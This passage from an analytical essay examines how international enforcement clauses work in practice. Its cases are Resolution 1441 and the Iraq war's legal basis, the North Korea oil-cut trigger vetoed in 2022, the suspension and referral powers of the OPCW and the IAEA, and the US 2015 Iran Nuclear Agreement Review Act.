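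Mexico and Ireland, both elected members, were blunter. Mexico said that force required "prior explicit authorization" from the Council. Ireland said that it understood material breach in the sense of the Vienna Convention, and that any action was for the Council to decide.

The United States and Britain took "no automaticity" to mean that the Council had to meet again before any war. Most of the other states that addressed the point described a further judgement by the Council, and Mexico and Ireland expressly required a decision. Under the American reading, the use of force could still be largely automatic, since the Council could meet without deciding anything and no state's right to attack would be affected.

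The negotiators knew they had left this open. Four days after the vote, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told Goldsmith that the resolution amounted to "Comply or else". Goldsmith replied that the question was "who was to decide the 'or else'", according to the Iraq Inquiry. Later that month, a British paper suggested that the resolution might contain a conditional authority to use force. Someone in the prime minister's office wrote on it, "Is this, tho' a hidden trigger?", and noted that Britain and the United States had denied there was one.

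### Does "consider" require a decision?

Goldsmith's advice gives both sides of the argument about whether paragraph 12 required a further Council decision. The argument that it did not starts from the Council's use of "consider" rather than "decide". The Council knew the difference, and France and Russia had tried and failed to get wording that required a decision. In paragraphs 1 and 4, the Council had also already found Iraq in material breach and specified what would count as a further material breach. On this view, it did not need to make another finding after such a breach.

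The opposing case relies on the words "for assessment" in paragraph 4, which make little sense if the Council had nothing left to assess. Paragraph 12 also gives the purpose of the meeting as securing "international peace and security", which echoes the Council's task under Article 39 of the UN Charter. If the Council did not have to make a decision, the meeting would be a formality, and Goldsmith pointed out that war could then go ahead even if "an overwhelming majority of the Council" opposed it.

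Goldsmith (2003) put the first argument more simply in public, in his written answer to Parliament on 17 March 2003, where he derived the authority to use force from the combined effect of Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441. According to a copy posted online as *Attorney General's Iraq response*, he added that the Council would have explicitly required a further decision if it had intended one. Kelly Craft made the same kind of argument in 2020 when she said that the Council could have written "currently" beside "participant".

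This kind of argument also supports the opposite reading. The Council did not write that states may use force if it fails to agree, nor did it repeat the words "all necessary means". It chose "consider" because its members would not have adopted a clear yes or a clear no.

The word "consider" matters less than what the law allowed if the Council made no decision. The word does not oblige the Council to decide, and on that narrow point the British and American lawyers were right. But the lack of a duty to decide does not itself authorise anyone to use force. Inaction by the Council favoured the states that wanted war if the 1990 authority to use force was only suspended, and favoured Iraq if the Charter's general ban on force applied until the Council lifted it. Singh and Kilroy (2003), in *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq*, concluded that an attack without a new resolution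 would break international law. Head of Legal, a British legal blog, agreed with Goldsmith that the revival argument was reasonable and that a second resolution was the safer course.

The second view of the default seems better. An exception to a ban on war should be clear, and statements made on the day of the vote show that many of the Council members who voted for Resolution 1441 did not think they had granted one. Goldsmith himself wrote that Britain had very little evidence, beyond American assurances and a couple of telegrams, that France had knowingly agreed to require only a discussion in the Council.

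### The second resolution

On 7 March the United States, Britain and Spain circulated a revised draft of the resolution that Goldsmith had called the safest course. The draft provides that Iraq will have failed to take its final opportunity "unless, on or before 17 March 2003, the Council concludes" that Iraq has cooperated fully.

The draft came close to a reverse veto, twelve years before Resolution 2231. If the Council did nothing by the deadline, Iraq would be in breach, and the United States or Britain could have blocked any resolution clearing it. The draft would have specified who decided, by when, and what followed if they did not act, which Resolution 1441 had not done. But it still had to pass under the ordinary voting rule, after the crisis had begun, when every member knew what a vote for it would lead to. By 12 March Blair and Straw had concluded that they could not get a majority,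 and the sponsors never put the draft to a vote.

In November, Straw had warned Goldsmith that trying and failing to get a second resolution would leave Britain worse off. Goldsmith also advised that Britain could not ignore a veto by calling it unreasonable, which some in London had hoped to do.

### How Britain reached its answer

In November 2002 Goldsmith was "not at all optimistic" about the legality of war without a further resolution. By late February, after hearing from Greenstock and from American officials, he thought there was a "reasonable case" that Resolution 1441 could revive the earlier authority to use force. He kept that phrase in his advice of 7 March but added that a court might well disagree. He also wrote that the argument needed "hard evidence" of Iraqi non-compliance, and that the inspectors' views on this would be highly significant.

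He used "reasonable case" to mean one that he would be content to argue in court with a reasonable prospect of success. Earlier British governments had gone to war on that standard, including over Kosovo in 1999. But two opposite readings of an ambiguous clause can both be reasonable, so a government that needs only a reasonable case can resolve every ambiguity in favour of acting.

The head of the armed forces and the government's senior civil service lawyer then asked for a plain answer on whether war would be lawful. On 13 March Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that it would be. The next day his office wrote to Blair's, asking him to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches, "as this is a judgment for the Prime Minister". A day later Blair's office replied that this was his "unequivocal view", although on 6 March he had told the Cabinet that the Security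 Council should determine whether Iraq had cooperated.

The Iraq Inquiry found it unclear what grounds Blair had relied on. Neither letter mentioned the inspectors, and Blair had not asked for advice on the evidence. The Cabinet received the short public answer of 17 March but never saw the advice of 7 March, which set out arguments on both sides. The Inquiry thought ministers should have seen that advice, but found that the Cabinet had not been misled. It took no position on whether the war was legal, which it considered a question for a court, but it called the way the government had settled the legal basis far from satisfactory.

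The Dutch government had supported the war politically, but in 2010 a Dutch inquiry under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Netherlands' supreme court, concluded that the war lacked an adequate basis in international law. It found that Resolution 1441 could not reasonably be read as allowing states to use force without a further Council decision. Some British officials had held the same view in 2003. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned over the decision to go to war, as Bindman recounts in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war*.

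### Can one state find the breach?

The American view has some appeal because whether Iraq let inspectors into a building is a matter of fact, which a Security Council vote could not change. But whether a refusal was serious enough to end a ceasefire is a judgement, and even the two allies judged it differently.

A week after the vote, the Foreign Office listed what Britain would treat as a material breach, including expelling the inspectors, hiding a weapons programme and a pattern of smaller obstructions. A delay of a few hours at a site would not count unless Iraq used it to smuggle something out or coach witnesses. The Foreign Office expected an American list to be tougher. President Bush was promising "zero tolerance", and a British diplomat in Washington reported that the hawks there would look for "the least breach" of the resolution's terms. The British defence secretary's office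 complained that many Americans could say only that they would know a material breach when they saw it, and that this was no basis for planning.

The Foreign Office reviewed seven occasions since 1991 on which the Security Council had found Iraq in material breach, and saw that members had generally been convinced that Iraq's act would seriously impede the inspectors. The drafters of Resolution 1441 could have written that test into paragraph 4. Washington would probably have resisted, because the test would have excused the minor violations that "zero tolerance" was meant to catch.

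The ambiguity produced a unanimous vote, and Iraq let the inspectors back in after four years, which it might not have done if the Council had split. But it also meant that in March 2003 each government could claim, more or less in good faith, that the others had already agreed to its reading. The members were now disagreeing about whether a war was legal, when they might have settled the question with a few more weeks of drafting the previous November.

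### From force to sanctions

Sanctions are easier to justify legally than war. The UN Charter bans force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so the United States and Britain needed some claim to that authority to invade Iraq. Governments can usually restrict their own trade without asking the Council, and need it to find a breach mainly so that other states must restrict theirs too.

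Force and sanctions also depend on other governments to different degrees. In 2003 the United States and its allies could act on a disputed reading of Resolution 1441 because they had the troops. The disputed US notification on Iran in 2020 failed because other governments and UN officials had to carry out the sanctions. A clause that is vague about who decides whether a breach has occurred is therefore more dangerous when the penalty is force, and more likely to go unenforced when the penalty is sanctions.

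A mistaken sanction does less damage than a mistaken invasion, so drafters can accept weaker proof and shorter deadlines for sanctions. But UN sanctions can be hard to undo, because a permanent member can veto a resolution to lift them.

Resolution 2231 avoids the worst gap in Resolution 1441 by stating what follows if the Council fails to agree. Its rule on who decides that a breach has occurred is close to the American position of 2003, which Goldsmith had thought no other state shared. Its standard for a breach, "significant non-performance," is as undefined as the breach that was said to end the ceasefire with Iraq, so Iran's defenders had little to gain by arguing that Iran's breaches were too small.

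## North Korea's declared trigger and the 2022 veto

In Resolution 1441 the Security Council warned Iraq of "serious consequences" without describing them. It was eventually more specific with North Korea, saying it would cut the country's oil supply further if it tested another nuclear weapon or launched another intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). North Korea launched more ICBMs in 2022, and China and Russia vetoed the cut.

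### From "significant action" to petroleum

The Council's early promises were vague. In April 2012, after a North Korean launch, it said it was determined to act if there was another launch or a nuclear test, according to Security Council Report's *S/PRST/2012/13*. This was a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members but carries less legal force than a resolution. In Resolution 2087 of January 2013, the Council promised "significant action", according to a summary by the U.S. Mission to the United Nations, and two months later, in Resolution 2094, it promised "further significant measures" (*FACT SHEET UN Security Council Resolution 2094 on North Korea*).

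These phrases did not require any specific action, but the Council acted on them for years. Susan Rice, then the American ambassador, said in *Remarks by Ambassador Susan E. Rice* that the Council was "clearly committed" by the wording of Resolution 2087, and the Council went on to adopt Resolution 2094. In 2016 and 2017 it responded to North Korean tests and launches with six more sanctions resolutions.

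The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2397 (2017)* on 22 December 2017, after North Korea (the DPRK) launched an ICBM the month before. Paragraph 28 repeats the promise in earlier resolutions of "further significant measures" after any nuclear test or launch. In the same paragraph, the Council "decides" that it "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum" if North Korea conducts another nuclear test, launches a missile of intercontinental range, or conducts a launch that contributes to developing a missile of that range.

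The same resolution set the caps that any such action would lower.

| | Crude oil | Refined petroleum |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cap under Resolution 2397 | 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons | 500,000 barrels |
| What that cap changed in 2017 | Held supplies at their existing level | Cut the previous cap by 75 percent |
| Yearly cap in the American draft of May 2022 | 3 million barrels or 393,750 tons | 375,000 barrels |

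The 75 percent figure comes from the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017), and the account of the crude cap comes from the United Nations (2017).

### A decision addressed to the Council

The word "decides" normally signals a binding obligation. In paragraph 5 of Resolution 2397, for example, the Council decides that all member states "shall prohibit" sales of refined petroleum above the cap. In paragraph 28, however, the Council decides only what it will do itself. That paragraph gave governments no instruction, and lowering the cap still required a new resolution with nine votes and no veto.

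The clause also leaves out most of what a penalty needs to take effect. It describes the trigger fairly well and identifies the goods to be restricted, but it doesn't specify the size of the cut, a deadline, or who determines whether a missile had intercontinental range. The Council could have satisfied the wording by lowering the cap by one barrel, even years later.

Paragraph 5 does contain a measure that needs no vote. The secretary of the Council's North Korea sanctions committee must warn all governments when reported sales of refined petroleum reach 75, 90 and 95 percent of the cap. At 95 percent, the secretary also tells them to stop selling for the rest of the year. This works only if suppliers report their sales. The American draft of 2022 listed five ships that had delivered refined petroleum to North Korea since 2019 without timely reports to the committee.

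### The launches of 2022

North Korea launched no ICBMs for more than four years after Resolution 2397. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador in 2022, suggested that the Council's commitment had produced this pause. The commitment may have helped, but the pause also overlapped with North Korea's negotiations with the United States in 2018 and 2019, and Russia's ambassador credited Pyongyang with conciliatory steps in those years.

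By late May 2022, Thomas-Greenfield counted six ICBM launches that year. In *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday's Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022), Security Council Report counted two, on 24 March and 25 May. The higher count may include tests of parts of a missile system, which paragraph 28 covers if they contribute to developing an ICBM. Either count was enough to trigger the promised action.

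The United States gave all members a draft on 12 April that cut the oil caps by half. Some members objected that the existing caps already gave North Korea less oil than it needed, and that a deep cut would hurt the population more than the weapons programmes. The United States reduced the cut to a quarter.

The draft's final text appears in the *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2022). Both paragraphs that would have lowered the oil caps recall paragraph 28. The draft would also have banned cruise missile launches and tobacco sales to North Korea, stopped the country's exports of mineral fuels and watches, and frozen the assets of the Lazarus Group, a hacking group that the United States linked to North Korean intelligence. It would have made humanitarian exemptions easier to get. For the next launch, the draft provided only for "further significant measures", the wording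 used in 2013, though it would not have repealed paragraph 28.

On 26 May, thirteen Council members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it. This was the Council's first split over North Korea sanctions since they began in 2006, according to DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022).

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said more sanctions would escalate the confrontation and the oil cuts would "sever a lifeline" for ordinary people during a coronavirus outbreak. He blamed the United States for failing to reciprocate North Korea's concessions of 2018. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, called new sanctions a dead end and "mistaken, ineffective and inhumane". Both also complained about American military alliances in the region. Kenya shared some of the humanitarian concerns and said it regretted the policy of protracted sanctions, but voted for the draft.

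### A broken commitment or a permitted choice

Nebenzya did not mention paragraph 28. Zhang responded to the argument that earlier resolutions required action by saying that the kind of action "should be decided through consultations, not dictated by a single member". That would be a good answer to the promises of "significant action" in 2012 and 2013, since almost anything can count as that, but it is a poor answer to paragraph 28, where the Council had already chosen the kind of action. Instead of a resolution, China and Russia wanted a presidential statement, which cannot lower an oil cap.

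Zhang's better argument was that China's vote is its own "prerogative". Paragraph 28 did not tell any member how to vote. Thomas-Greenfield said she was only asking China to support resolutions it had already agreed to. Japan's ambassador, whose country had presided over the Council in December 2017, also pointed out that every permanent member had accepted the clause.

China and Russia had some discretion, because the clause left the size and timing of the cut open. They could have proposed a 5 percent cut, or asked to wait until the outbreak was over. Instead, according to Security Council Report, they opposed the draft starting in the first round of talks, kept promoting their own proposal to ease sanctions, and apparently stayed away from the last round. Thomas-Greenfield said they never showed her a draft of the statement they wanted. They seem to have refused any cut, which the clause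 did not allow. They broke a political commitment, but probably not a legal duty.

China and Russia had one fair complaint. In paragraph 28 of Resolution 2397, the Council affirms that it is prepared to "strengthen, modify, suspend or lift" the sanctions in light of North Korea's compliance, and it had given Pyongyang no relief after 2018. But both countries voted in 2017 for that text, which says the Council is only "prepared" to ease sanctions but "decides" to tighten them.

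The United States could have tested the trigger more cleanly by proposing a draft with only the oil cuts, which would have left China and Russia nothing else to object to. Zhang had singled out the oil cuts for criticism, so the two countries would probably have vetoed that draft too, but they would have been rejecting the exact point they had accepted in 2017.

### Debates and monitors

A month before the vote, the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat and none has a veto, adopted Resolution 76/262. It requires the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto in the Council, and invites the Council to send the Assembly a report on the veto. The North Korean case was the first to trigger the rule, and China and Russia defended their votes before the Assembly on 8 June. DW's *In landmark UN meeting, China and Russia defend veto* calls the value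 of the session "almost entirely symbolic". China and Russia had already explained their votes at length in the Council, and the Assembly could not reverse the result.

Russia's next veto on North Korea did more damage because it ended the Panel of Experts that investigated sanctions violations. The sanctions have no end date, so Russia could not remove the oil caps without a resolution, which the United States could veto. The panel, however, needed renewal every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024 while China abstained, as tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan* recounts, and the panel closed the following month. The Iran panel ended in much the same way in September 2026.

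In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) as a replacement outside the UN. No permanent member can veto its work. In October 2025 it reported on North Korean cyber operations, and in September 2026 on North Korean workers abroad. The team gave 35 countries advance notice of the second report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), and a chance to respond.

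The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, a summary by eleven governments, reports that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad, nearly all of them in China and Russia. The team estimates that they earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Paragraph 8 of Resolution 2397 required governments to send such workers home by December 2019, with a few exceptions. Unlike the oil clause, that paragraph gives governments a binding instruction and a deadline, but at least 17 countries are still suspected of ignoring it.

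The upper estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lower one, and the evidence comes from public sources and governments that all support the sanctions. The team says it is highly confident in its findings but cannot verify every media report it uses. The UN panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss as Western claims. North Korea accused the new team of fabricating the labour report, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026).

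The reports may have had some influence on the governments that already wanted to enforce the sanctions. In late October 2026, the eleven countries and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean cyber activity and overseas workers (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). The eleven countries still want the UN panel restored.

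### Paragraph 28 as a reverse veto

The Council could have written the oil clause so that a veto would let the cut go ahead:

> *Decides* that, if any member of the Council notifies it that the DPRK has conducted a nuclear test or launched a ballistic missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the yearly amounts in paragraphs 4 and 5 shall each fall by 25 per cent at the end of the thirtieth day after the notification, unless the Council has adopted a resolution to keep them unchanged.

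If the United States had sent a notification on 24 March 2022, the lower caps would have applied from 24 April, a month before the actual vote. To stop the caps, China and Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

This version would need more precision than the original, because a mistake would have immediate effects. North Korea usually fires its long-range missiles on steep paths that end in the sea nearby, so someone has to calculate how far they could have flown. If each launch cut the caps by a quarter of what remained, two launches would reduce the crude cap from 4 million barrels to 2.25 million, and six would reduce it to about 712,000. The dispute over whether North Korea had launched two ICBMs or six would then determine how much fuel the country could legally import. Limiting the cuts to one a year, or setting a minimum for the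 caps, would reduce that problem.

Russia and China would almost certainly have rejected such a clause in 2017. They had accepted a reverse veto for Iran two years earlier, but as part of a deal that lifted sanctions and limited Iran's nuclear programme. The Council was offering North Korea no relief in December 2017, so Russia and China would have given up their veto without getting anything comparable in return. Resolution 2231 had also ruled out treating the Iranian arrangement as a precedent. Any Council member could have started the cuts, including the United States, where the Trump administration was threatening both North Korea and the Iran deal. The United States could then have vetoed any attempt to raise the caps again.

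China had a more specific reason to refuse, since it supplies most of North Korea's crude oil. It had agreed to hold crude supplies at their existing level, which was a small concession. Russia had also protected its own trade through paragraph 16 of the resolution, which exempts Russian coal that passes through the North Korean port of Rajin on its way to other countries.

China and Russia might have accepted a much smaller clause that made a single cut to refined petroleum and lapsed after a year unless North Korea launched again. A 25 percent cut would have lowered the yearly cap by 125,000 barrels. China and Russia would still have had to enforce it against their own suppliers.

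## Standing penalties in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA Statute

In 2022, China and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have cut North Korea's oil imports. They have no veto in the IAEA or in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each organisation's founding treaty lists penalties for members that break the rules, and the members can impose them by majority vote. In practice, both organisations have mostly reported violators to the UN, where the veto applies.

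### Four steps in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW's 193 members meet as the Conference of the States Parties. They elect an Executive Council of 41 governments to handle compliance between sessions, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General carries out inspections. Article VIII of the Convention sets out what each body does, and Article XII contains the penalties. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces Article XII in full in *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*.

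| Step | Who decides | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the state to put matters right by a deadline | Executive Council | Two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41 |
| Restrict or suspend the state's rights if it misses the deadline | Conference, on the Executive Council's recommendation | Two-thirds of members present and voting |
| Recommend collective measures, if banned activities may seriously damage the Convention's purpose | Conference | Two-thirds of members present and voting |
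| Refer the case to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, if it is of particular gravity | Conference, or the Executive Council if the case is also urgent | As above for each body |

The Executive Council needs 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In the Conference, only votes for and against count. The Conference must also seek consensus first, and its chair must delay a contested vote for 24 hours while members try to reach it.

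The wording gives the Conference and its members wide discretion not to act. The Conference "may" suspend rights or recommend collective measures. It must refer grave cases to the UN, but it decides which cases are grave enough. Members can also ignore its recommendations.

### Syria's suspension

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under Western pressure over poison gas attacks, and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. Between August 2016 and October 2017, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal that November, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to set up their own investigation team, a decision Russia could oppose but not veto.

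The new team reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on Ltamenah in March 2017. On 9 July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks and its remaining weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its 2013 declaration. The decision needed 28 votes and passed by 29 to 3, with nine abstentions. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of these things.

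On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. If abstentions had counted as votes cast, the decision would have needed 91 votes in favour and would have failed.

The suspension came four years and eight months after the first finding against Syria, and about seven years after the earliest of the attacks. The steps in the Convention took only nine months of that time. It took nearly two and a half years to replace the investigation that Russia had ended and get the new team's first report.

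The penalty was light. Under the OPCW decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria lost its vote in the Conference of the States Parties and the Executive Council, its right to stand for the Council and its right to hold office. As Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, it could still attend meetings and submit documents, and all its obligations continued. Its vote in the Conference was one of 193, and 87 members had just voted for the penalty.

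In November 2023 the Conference recommended collective measures for the first time. It asked members to use their own laws to stop certain precursor chemicals and dual-use manufacturing equipment from reaching Syria (OPCW, 2023). The governments most likely to comply, in Europe and North America, had already restricted such sales for years.

Neither penalty moved Bashar al-Assad's government to meet the three conditions. Syria began cooperating after rebels overthrew his government in December 2024, which fits Roberts's 2001 finding that compliance was rarely restored without a change of regime. The new government opened suspected sites, handed over documents and, on 15 June 2026, added undeclared facilities and munitions to Syria's declaration.

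Two weeks later, 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised were still open. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would recover its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed everything required, so it did not yet qualify. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), however, the Conference had already let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and had added that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. The exception was sensible because, without it, the government that was opening Assad's sites would still have been penalised for his conduct.

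### The IAEA's penalties

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22. Articles XII.C and XIX of the IAEA Statute, which governments approved in 1956, contain the following measures.

| Measure | Who decides | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Call on the state to remedy non-compliance at once | Board, which must do so if it finds non-compliance | Simple majority of those present and voting |
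| Report the state to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | Board, which must do so | The same |
| Cut assistance, or recall materials and equipment, if the state does not correct matters in a reasonable time | Board, which may do so | The same |
| Suspend the rights of a member that persistently violates the Statute or its agreements | General Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Two-thirds of members present and voting |
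| Remove the vote of a member that owes two years' contributions | Nobody, because it follows from the debt | None, though the General Conference may excuse the member |

The IAEA Statute's only automatic penalty is for unpaid bills. In the vote on Iran on 9 September 2026, one Board member could not vote because of its debts, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. This penalty is easy to make automatic because anyone can check whether a member has paid. Deciding whether a state has broken its inspection agreement takes judgement, and the Statute leaves that to a vote.

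Recalling materials would have been a serious threat if the agency had become the supplier its founders intended. Several articles of the Statute describe how members would give the agency nuclear material to store and distribute for approved projects. A state that enriches its own uranium loses little if the agency asks for its equipment back.

### Findings and what followed

The Board has made these findings of non-compliance against the five states:

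| State | Board's decision (for, against, abstaining) | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Condemned Iraq, which was already under sanctions |
| North Korea | April 1993 (28–2–4) | Asked it to reconsider leaving the NPT |
| North Korea | February 2003 (31–0–2) | Expressed concern, and imposed no sanctions until a nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya | March 2004 (no vote) | Welcomed Libya's decision to give up its programme |
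| Iran | Finding in September 2005 (22–1–12), report in February 2006 (27–3–5) | Demanded a halt to enrichment, then imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | June 2011 (17–6–11) | Discussed it and took no action |
| Iran | Finding in June 2025 (19–3–11), report in September 2026 (23–3–8) | Held a meeting on 27 October 2026 |

Libya had disclosed its own weapons programme, so the Board praised its cooperation and reported the case for information only. The Syrian case concerned a suspected reactor that Israel had destroyed in 2007. Seventeen votes, from less than half the Board, were enough to report Syria because abstentions did not count.

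Only two of the reports, on North Korea in 2003 and Iran in 2006, led to new sanctions within a few years and so look like successes for enforcement. North Korea's sanctions were more a response to its nuclear test than to its referral, so Iran is the only clear success.

The Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds but sets no deadline. The Board twice found Iran in non-compliance and reported it only later, after more than four months in 2005–06 and almost fifteen months in 2025–26. Each report needed a second vote, which made the duty largely discretionary and let the sponsors threaten Iran with a report while they negotiated, much as the E3 did with their unused right to snapback.

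The 2025 finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain over years of investigation, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board voted on 12 June, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the resolution of that month told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it.)

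Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei blamed the American and Israeli attacks for what the Board called non-compliance. The attacks cannot explain the uranium traces, because the finding came before them. His argument is a better answer to the newer complaint that Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

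Britain, France, Germany and the United States sponsored the referral of 9 September 2026, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action in the Security Council (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). The sponsors also had less to gain than from the 2006 referral, because in their view the sanctions that followed it had been back in force since 2025.

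The referral did give them a reason to discuss Iran in the Security Council that does not depend on the disputed Resolution 2231, but it made no visible difference to the votes. A News reported that the Council adopted the agenda for its 27 October meeting by eleven votes to two with two abstentions, the same split as in March. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the meeting that inspectors had been available to return for many months and were working only at the Bushehr power reactor. In November the four sponsors were again asking the Board to demand access to the bombed sites.

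### What the penalties cost

The Board has cut technical assistance to two of these states. In June 1994 it suspended all but medical assistance to North Korea, which left the IAEA within days. Article XVIII of the Statute lets a member leave by written notice, so the penalty, though easy to impose, was also easy to escape.

In March 2007, the Board stopped or limited 22 of 55 assistance projects for Iran. It was following Security Council Resolution 1737, which had restricted such aid three months earlier to purposes like food, farming and medicine. The Statute allowed the Board to cut the aid on its own authority, but it waited for the Council. Iran continued to expand its enrichment plant, which had never depended on these projects.

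The IAEA Board has never recommended suspending a state's membership rights for a safeguards violation. Suspension would probably have hurt Iran about as little as the OPCW's suspension hurt Syria. The only severe penalties were the Security Council's sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran, and national sanctions that governments would mostly have imposed anyway.

### Why they report

The penalties are probably light because these bodies decide by majority vote. Few governments would have joined an organisation in which a majority could cut off their trade, so governments let these bodies withdraw voting rights and technical help but left the power to order embargoes with the Security Council. When the IAEA Board wanted to change Iran's behaviour in 2006, the strongest measure available was to report Iran to the Council, which could bind every UN member.

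Reporting a state also takes only a simple majority of the Board, but suspending one would then take two-thirds of the votes in a General Conference of more than 170 members, many of which dislike nuclear pressure from the West. If a vote to suspend had failed, the state would have appeared to be cleared.

Inspectors also need the suspect state to let them in, and a state with nothing left to lose in the organisation has less reason to do so. Iran suspended cooperation in June 2025 under a law that cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks on its sites. Reporting Iran to the Security Council shifted the blame for any punishment to the Council and gave Iran less excuse to treat inspectors as the enemy, though that didn't help in 2026. With the Council blocked, the Board had to choose between a report that would lead to no action and penalties that would have little effect.

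### What inspectors add

Under Resolution 2231, a government may start snapback because it "believes" Iran has broken the deal, whereas inspectors have to provide details that others can check. For example, the OPCW's 2021 decision records that at about 6 a.m. on 24 March 2017, an Su-22 of the Syrian air force's 50th Brigade, flying from Shayrat airbase, dropped a sarin bomb on southern Ltamenah and affected at least 16 people.

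The OPCW's inspectors also had a good record on Syria. The Secretariat reported for years that it could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, while Assad's government denied hiding anything. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that its inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to WTOP's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of lessons for AI agreements, puts inspection powers first among the lessons it draws from the OPCW and the IAEA.

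Without access, though, inspectors can report little beyond what they could not verify. Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Western governments treated this as alarming. Russia and China argued in a joint statement that the inspections listed in the Director General's report showed Iran keeping its obligations, according to ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account hostile to Grossi. The listed inspections can't show this, because they did not cover the enriched uranium.

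Iran also fears that its enemies would use inspectors' information to choose targets. In September, the American delegate told the Council that inspectors had worked throughout the war in Ukraine, a worse war zone, according to Arab News. That answers the worry about inspectors' safety, but Ukraine wanted the inspectors there, and Iran's inspected sites have been bombed.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem, because the Conference can suspend a state for missing a deadline without proving what it has hidden. In July 2020 the Executive Council also committed in advance to recommending action if the Director-General reported that Syria had not completed the three measures. He only had to check the Secretariat's own files to establish whether Syria had made the declarations and resolved the open questions.

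## National laws that restore sanctions

A legislature can also commit its own government in advance to restoring sanctions, without any other country's agreement. The officials who carry out the penalties work for the same government that the law binds. The United States has tried this more often than most countries, largely because Congress writes the sanctions laws while presidents negotiate the deals that relax them.

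### The 2015 Review Act

Two months before the JCPOA was concluded, the U.S. Congress passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, which required the president to send it any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days. The president could not relax any sanctions law under the agreement for 30 days after Congress received it, or for 60 days if it arrived between 10 July and 7 September 2015, a period that includes Congress's summer break. The JCPOA arrived on 19 July, so American sanctions relief had to wait until mid-September.

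During that time Congress could approve the deal, disapprove it or do nothing, in which case the president could go ahead. A resolution of disapproval would have needed his signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. It never reached him, because 42 senators blocked it. The JCPOA could take effect with the support of well under half the Senate, whereas a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting.

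Once relief began, the president had to tell Congress at least every 90 days whether he could certify four things:

1. Iran was fully and verifiably carrying out the agreement.
2. Iran had not committed a material breach, or had cured it.
3. Iran had done nothing that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme.
4. Suspending the sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done, and vital to American national security.

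Unlike Resolution 2231, the Act defines a material breach as one that substantially helps Iran's nuclear programme, shortens the time Iran needs to build a weapon, or undermines the agreement's purposes. The third test is vague, but a president could check the first two against inspectors' figures. The fourth certification depends both on Iran's conduct and on whether the president thinks the deal is a good one.

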